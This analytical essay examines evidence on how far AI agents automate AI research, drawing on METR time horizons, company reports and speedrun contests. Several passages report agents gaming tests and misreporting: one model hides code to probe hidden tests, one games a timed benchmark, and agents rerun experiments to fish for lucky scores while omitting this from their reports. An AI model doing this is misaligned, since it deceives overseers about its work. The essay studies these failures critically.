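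The evidence on the second level comes from sessions in Claude Code. Another copy of Claude judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and a little background, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken a person two or three days.

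This result is impressive, but the model that graded the work came from the same family as the model that did it, and engineers chose which tasks to hand over. Even if we accept the result, about a quarter of the open-ended sessions did not clearly succeed without corrections.

Agents are also starting to do some of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. So the reviewer can catch bugs that people let through, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

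Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better in 51% of comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

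Anthropic warns that this comparison favors the model, because it picked moments when people had gone wrong. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions, ten of them mistakes, and the model would improve on six of the mistakes but spoil seven of the 90 good decisions. Handing all 100 to the model would then do more harm than good. A random sample of decisions would be a much better test.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

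OpenAI reported the agents' contribution in workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents work on limited parts of it at once. OpenAI also reported that every kind of research activity has increased since the start of the year, but that doesn't necessarily mean its models are improving faster.

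### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is better known for testing how long a task public models can finish, but here Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team did not try the unreleased models.

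METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

One piece of evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

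Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look bigger. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump, whereas the unreleased ones make a lasting change look more likely.

METR could not run a trial to measure how much of the speedup came from AI, because Anthropic had no comparable group of researchers working without AI. Instead, it weighed other explanations. It was confident that the speedup had not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took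 a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress was therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. But METR called its judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

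Readers can't check the reasoning either. Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI were also redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

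The two main conclusions therefore deserve different degrees of trust, because outsiders can partly check the faster rise in scores against public models but depend almost entirely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speedup, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

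### What faster progress implies about people

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and training with more computing power, so doubling the overall pace would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

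In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the strongest internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR considered this very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, about five times, for the speedup needed to double progress.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would mean that people were doing at most a tenth of the original work at their old pace. That would be a dramatic change, but the speedup still compares T with people working without AI. The remaining tenth could determine whether a model turns out well.

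More direct evidence came from METR, which reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. So T was probably still above A for the hardest work at Anthropic in October 2026. This doesn't show whether people were still improving the more routine software.

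### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google reached a different conclusion about its own progress in the same month. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and found that people were still involved even though AI was automating some steps.

People's continued involvement is more relevant to the centaur phase than the share of code AI wrote, because it concerns what people did rather than who typed the code. But it's unclear whether they improved the work or only approved changes that would have been just as good without them.

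In an interview published the following month, on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that he meant AI that helps people design, train and debug new models, and that he said people would keep overseeing the process. Others use the term for an AI that designs its successor entirely on its own.

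Both accounts could be true. AI might do a lot of the work while the pace of progress stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. The interview also came later than the safety report, after Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. But those versions offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their quick release is weak evidence of faster progress. The lab may also have changed its mind, or its chief may have given AI more credit in a newspaper interview than the company did in the report.

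Neither account suggests that Google DeepMind could do without its engineers.

### Writing code and directing it

An agent can write all of a program while a person determines whether it is any good. Suppose a shop's accountant tells an agent to round tax once per invoice, and the agent then writes 2,000 lines of code. That instruction made every invoice correct if the agent would otherwise have rounded tax on each line of the invoice, but it made no difference if the agent already knew the rule. AI's share of the code is 100% in either case.

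Other published figures come closer to measuring what people contribute, but they are also ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. The staff may have less to correct, or they may be paying less attention because Claude usually gets things right. A company might also keep people involved in code changes out of habit, long after people had stopped improving most of the changes.

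In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed better measures, which track how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The company has published the percentage of tasks at different levels of automation and how it has changed over time. These figures should show people handing over the lead to agents, but people might do that because agents are faster or cheaper, even if the two working together would still get a better result.

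An AI company could measure how much difference human direction makes by randomly choosing some projects for agents to finish without guidance, then checking over the following months whether these turned out worse than the rest. If they did not, that would show that people no longer decide the outcome. Most of the necessary data would be easy to collect, since AI companies already log what their agents do.

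### What the companies stand to gain

AI companies sell the agents whose abilities they report, so they have a motive to exaggerate. Gear Live (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* that OpenAI set the goal for its automated research intern, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced that it had succeeded. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist published a call for a slowdown at the same time. That may be another motive, since anyone who wants a slowdown has reason to stress how fast AI is advancing.

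But companies can also have reasons to play down their progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

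An earlier risk report had a similar problem. It used a staff survey to support the claim that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

So the likely direction of the bias depends on the document. A company advertising its agents may overstate what they do alone, and one assessing their dangers may understate it. Statements that go against their document's purpose are the most credible. Google had no need to overstate how far AI was automating its research in a safety report, and Anthropic had little to gain commercially by admitting that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

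## How long a task agents can finish alone

Once a company offers a model to customers, outsiders can test it independently. The best-known result of such tests is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task. Trials and company records mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the time horizon measures agents working alone (A).

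### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which starts by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. The paper used two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it, or an estimate if nobody did. An agent then attempts the same tasks without help, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

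Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks, ten of each length:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks the agent completes, out of ten | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 27% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 12% |

The curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and b are the ones that make the observed results most likely. For this agent, h is four hours and b is about 0.73.

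The four hours refer to how long a task would take a person. The agent might finish it in ten minutes. Anthropic blurred this distinction when it wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, since METR's figure was for tasks that would take a person that long. An agent with a four-hour horizon can also fail shorter tasks and complete longer ones. This agent fails three of the ten one-hour tasks but completes one that would take a person 64 hours.

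### 50% or 80%

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. On the curve above, the chance of success is 80% for tasks of about 36 minutes, less than a sixth of the 50% horizon. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a task has to be much shorter for an agent to be much more reliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's first estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

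Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is the better guide to unsupervised work depends on whether failures can be detected. If automatic tests can detect bad work, a company can let the agent try again. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time, though the real gain would be smaller because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. If failures can't be detected, half of the work the agent delivers at its 50% horizon will be wrong. The 80% horizon is then the better guide, though one task in five still goes wrong at that length.

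A payments company might require a 99% success rate. On a curve drawn through GPT-5's two time horizons, that corresponds to tasks of about half a minute. This estimate extrapolates too far to be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks in the test would be enough to hide a 99% success rate, but it shows that an agent with a time horizon of hours can still be far from doing work that nobody needs to check.

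*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the 80% horizon also grows exponentially. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, or roughly two and a half doublings. If that ratio holds and horizons double every 3.6 months, as the latest estimate suggests, agents will complete 80% of tasks of a given length about nine months after they first complete half of them.

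### From minutes to a working week

In early 2024, the best Claude model could complete software tasks that took people about four minutes. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that took people about a working week. The estimates with intervals for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-measured older models in January with a larger set of tasks. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

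| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
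| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took its contractors eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can't tell from the data where its success rate would fall below 50%. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions.

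METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

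The two figures fit the earlier record. Going from 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at that rate, about the time between Opus 4.5 and the models of autumn 2026.

In METR's original paper, the doubling time was about seven months for the period since 2019. Progress has clearly sped up since then, but it is less clear whether it sped up further during 2026. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. The new estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that interval. Counting only models since 2024, the January estimate was 89 days, which is shorter than the new one. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older tasks gave 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023.

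### How firm the numbers are

Critics have long complained that the result depends on too few long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, 14 tasks drove the estimates for the best models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it completed none of the tasks that took two to four hours. A smooth curve cannot drop from 60% straight to zero, so those failures also lowered the curve for shorter tasks.

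METR responded in January by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR still called the interval very wide.

Another weakness is that METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates, because paying skilled people to spend weeks on a test is expensive. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the estimates for long tasks were off by a different factor from those for short ones.

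In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

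METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's figures suggest.

The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on, which pushes the error the other way. A skilled contractor has to read an unfamiliar program before changing it, whereas the developers in METR's first randomized trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. If a job takes a newcomer eight hours and an insider two, an agent that can only just do it has an eight-hour horizon by METR's measure but a two-hour horizon measured against the insider. METR's standard of relevant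 expertise is reasonable for comparing models, but the human-led teams that agents would have to catch up with are mostly insiders.

Some models cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. Outside a test, an agent that looks for ways around the checks particularly needs a person watching it.

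The doubling time is therefore the most reliable of these numbers, while the estimated horizon for any recent model could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, so the tasks have clear goals and results. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objected in 2025 that the tasks left out kinds of problems that models were bad at, such as visual puzzles that people could often solve in a few minutes. Visual puzzles hardly matter for software engineering, but vague goals do, and so does work whose quality only becomes clear later. AI companies can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can score, so agents will tend to do better on a test made up of such tasks than on other work.

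METR largely accepted this criticism. The November update includes tasks that require judgment, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The task is quite close to what a senior engineer does when deciding what to build for a demanding customer, except that here the customers also scored the work.

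In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR probably used a collection of arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which was also one of the five tasks that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Rating an argument is a little like reviewing a design before anyone has built it, because no test can settle the matter. But rating arguments is less like software engineering than designing evaluations is, so this result is weaker evidence about the centaur phase.

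Models have improved considerably at designing evaluations over the past year. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design. Two verbal grades are also not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks.

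METR's tests of individual models show the same unevenness. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long research projects. In September, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Fable 5.1, but limited that judgment to verifiable tasks.

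Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI won't replace software engineers, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models fell short. The results support Kapoor's view that human judgment still matters, though the change since last year suggests humans' advantage is shrinking.

### Real tasks at OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

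That 46% success rate is far below what METR's chart would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's should complete nearly 90% of three-hour tasks. A rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of only two to three hours, perhaps a fifteenth of a working week.

The gap is even larger at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. Naam also found that horizons on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

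People disagree about what this gap means. Naam thinks benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, so the charts overstate both what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support this view. Hong (2026), who reports them in an article on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, found that no model met the standard for employees.

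Naam also lists objections. One is that the calculation estimated each model's score on METR's tasks from a general index of AI ability, which may not be the right measure. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

One objection is that some of the real tasks may be impossible. METR can remove faulty tasks from its set, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If a quarter of the requests at every length were like that, even a perfect agent would complete only 75% of them, so its 80% horizon would be zero. This could help explain why the gap seems to be about twice as large at 80% as at 50%.

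There are also more ordinary explanations. Employees may leave out background that a colleague would already know, whereas METR's instructions have to make sense to a stranger. Employees may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

If agents fail because they lack background, an employee can supply it, and a human-led team (T) will do better than agents alone, as in the centaur phase. If the tasks are impossible, the team will fail too, and that part of the gap is irrelevant to how much people add. OpenAI could find out how much each explanation matters by counting the failed tasks that its employees later finished with the same agents.

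### What the time horizon leaves out

METR times people only to measure how long tasks are, and it never compares an agent with a person who is using agents. Suppose agents alone complete half of all 40-hour tasks, and an engineer who spends three hours guiding the same agents completes 90% of them. The centaur phase would then be far from over for such tasks. It would be over if the engineer's guidance made no difference, but the agents' time horizon would still be 40 hours.

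Agents that can finish longer tasks alone may still not catch up with human-led teams, because better agents also help the teams. METR could compare the two by giving the same tasks to these teams and fitting a second curve. If the teams' horizon were 160 hours and the agents' were 40, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the teams' horizon would stay four times as long. The agents would catch up only if their horizon grew faster than the teams', and a chart of agents alone is not enough to tell whether this is happening.

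## Tests that compare agents alone with people and with mixed teams

A test of whether agents alone (A) have caught up with human-led teams (T) must give both the same brief, budget and deadline. Ideally, a third group, people without AI (H), gets them too. Judges then score the results without knowing who produced them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a whole software product, but several studies include parts of one.

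Suppose the online shop will pay $20,000 for a new checkout built within two weeks. A mixed team might spend $12,000 on engineers' time and $8,000 on agents. Agents alone could spend the whole $20,000 on computing. A test that didn't count the engineers' pay would favour the mixed team.

The result could also depend on the budget. At $150 an hour, $50 buys 20 minutes of an engineer's time, which may be too little to understand the problem, so agents alone might do best on a job that small. Researchers should therefore repeat the test at several budgets and draw a curve for each group showing the quality of its work at each budget. The centaur phase would be over at any budget where the mixed team's curve was no higher than the agents' curve.

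If mixed teams did no better than agents alone, the results of people working without AI would help explain why. If those people did worse than both, the agents would no longer need human help. If they did better than both, the teams were probably leaving too much to the agents.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

One of the closest approaches so far is a pilot that Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The participants all had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

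Nobody has to give up AI in this design, so it avoids the refusals and withheld tasks that spoiled METR's second randomized trial. Counting only active time also makes it easier to account for people doing something else while an agent runs.

The 1.8-fold speedup compares two kinds of human-led team, so it shows how much a better model raises T, but not whether Fable 5 would have done just as well without the participants. Testing that would require giving Fable 5 the same script to work on alone. Researchers would have to fix the computing cost or the number of days rather than active human time, because agents alone use no human time.

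They could also randomly assign participants to spend zero, one, four or eight hours guiding the same agent. If eight hours of guidance produced no better script than none, the centaur phase would be over for this task. If the first hour helped and the other seven didn't, a team would still be worth having, but it would need only about an hour of a person's time.

### People and agents on the same budget

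In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that people needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 worth of work, for each 1% cut in training time. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

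METR then let six models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each had up to $10,000, including computing costs, and five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The best two models were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. At METR's rate, a person would have gained about 4% for the same money.

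With a small budget, however, the agents did better than people. METR estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people do equally well, at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates are very rough. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could buy a 1% gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if that gain cost them $10,000. The agents also ran their experiments wastefully, but METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have increased their largest gain.

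The contest's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, also reviewed the agents' work and would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5. The maintainer called one of these changes, a better way of loading data, the "coolest" of the batch, but thought the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agents had tuned them to the exact finishing line.

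METR explains the shape of the agents' curve by comparing research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach and then stall, so running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. This would also explain why a mixed team could do better than either partner. Suppose an agent gains 1% with its first $1,000 but only another 0.5% with the next $9,000, while a person gains 1% for every $2,500:

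| How the team spends $10,000 | Gain |
|---|---|
| All on the agent | 1.5% |
| All on the person | 4% |
| $1,000 on the agent, then $9,000 on the person | 4.6% |

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the agent's finds don't make it harder for the person to find others. METR expects a mixed team to do at least as well as either people or agents alone if people use the agents efficiently, but notes that the developers in its first randomized trial were slower with AI. It thinks an experiment with mixed teams would be very informative, though difficult to organise.

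If agents improve enough, their curve may lie above the people's at every budget, and the expenditure horizon will no longer exist. Agents alone will then do better than people alone on that task, though perhaps not better than mixed teams.

### Contests against human records

Agents came much closer to the best human result in another branch of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants mainly change the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model after each step. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, which worked alone without internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry at the time, which the contest had not yet accepted, needed 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap.

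Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results in full, including these:

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

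Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after a day, so more than half of its progress came later. This suggests that the newest agents, working alone, no longer stall as early as those in METR's test. But Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the table shows each model's stronger runs rather than its typical ones.

Almost every model found the same ideas, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models ran their experiments better. They reran experiments with borderline results before relying on them, and retried failed ideas when a change to the program meant those ideas might now work. Weaker models dropped ideas after a single bad run, even when their own bug had caused it.

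METR mentions AI-assisted contributions to the speedrun, so the people who set the "human" record may have used agents. If they did, the contest compares agents alone with mixed teams, though not on equal terms, because those people could read one another's entries. A list of records also leaves out failed attempts, as METR (2026) noted in April, so nobody knows how much effort went into the 2,600 steps.

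The record has also changed within months. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.7 had taken the record with 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. By August, that result would have been 330 steps behind the record. Agents have done much worse from other starting points. In a test by the company Intology, cited by Prime Intellect, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

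An AI agent has beaten the record in the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train a program to recognise small images with 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single GPU. Fable 5 cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, an improvement of 7.6%, by starting the training on shrunken images, a trick common in similar contests but new to this one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record.

But Fable 5's entry had appeared to be 22% faster. The agent had moved some of the work outside the timed part of the program, and it had left the GPU idle for a minute before the clock started so that it would run cooler and faster. In other runs, it repeatedly submitted identical copies of its program, hoping to land on a fast machine. In its notes, the agent distinguished these tricks from what it called "genuine" speedups. Separating the two took an audit after the run, and such audits are one way a person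 could still make the agents' work more useful.

Anthropic has reported that its automated alignment researcher, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, beat experienced researchers' proposals within six hours. To be relevant to the centaur phase, the test would have to compare the agents alone with the same researchers using the same agents for those six hours.

### Where agents fell short

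Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a harder research task, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the paper describing that method, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong older method.

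Fable 5 failed to improve on it. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain, but its method slowed training down. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and left out gains due to chance, the figure was 15%.

The agents' reports were more favorable. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on these agents alone would have paid thousands of dollars for computing and been told, wrongly, that the work had succeeded.

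Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several poor results. So agents had trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that models from 2025 also struggled to reproduce known improvements to NanoGPT, even with detailed hints.

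InnovationEval is hard on the agents because Epoch AI chose a paper whose method worked, while many research projects produce no useful method. If ten research teams each had 3,000 GPU-hours and the same brief, most might fail too. One paper is also a small sample. Owen and Bye expect results to improve, since recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

In Epoch AI's trial, Hong tested six models on the company's own staff's work, and none met the standard for employees. The trial doesn't rely on a single famous success. The models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still not be good enough for the job. Employees presumably use AI themselves, which would put the standard closer to T than to H. But the result doesn't show how much help the models would have needed to meet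 the standard.

### When a score is enough

Agents alone seem to do best when a score quickly shows whether a change has helped, and worse when they have to choose the goal or judge the result themselves. METR's assessments of new models fit this pattern. METR rated Claude Mythos 5.2 highly on verifiable tasks, based largely on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that METR (2026) describes as constrained, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

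The same split appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. The equivalent in software would be agents that are better than people at working out how to build a feature but usually no better at deciding which feature to build.

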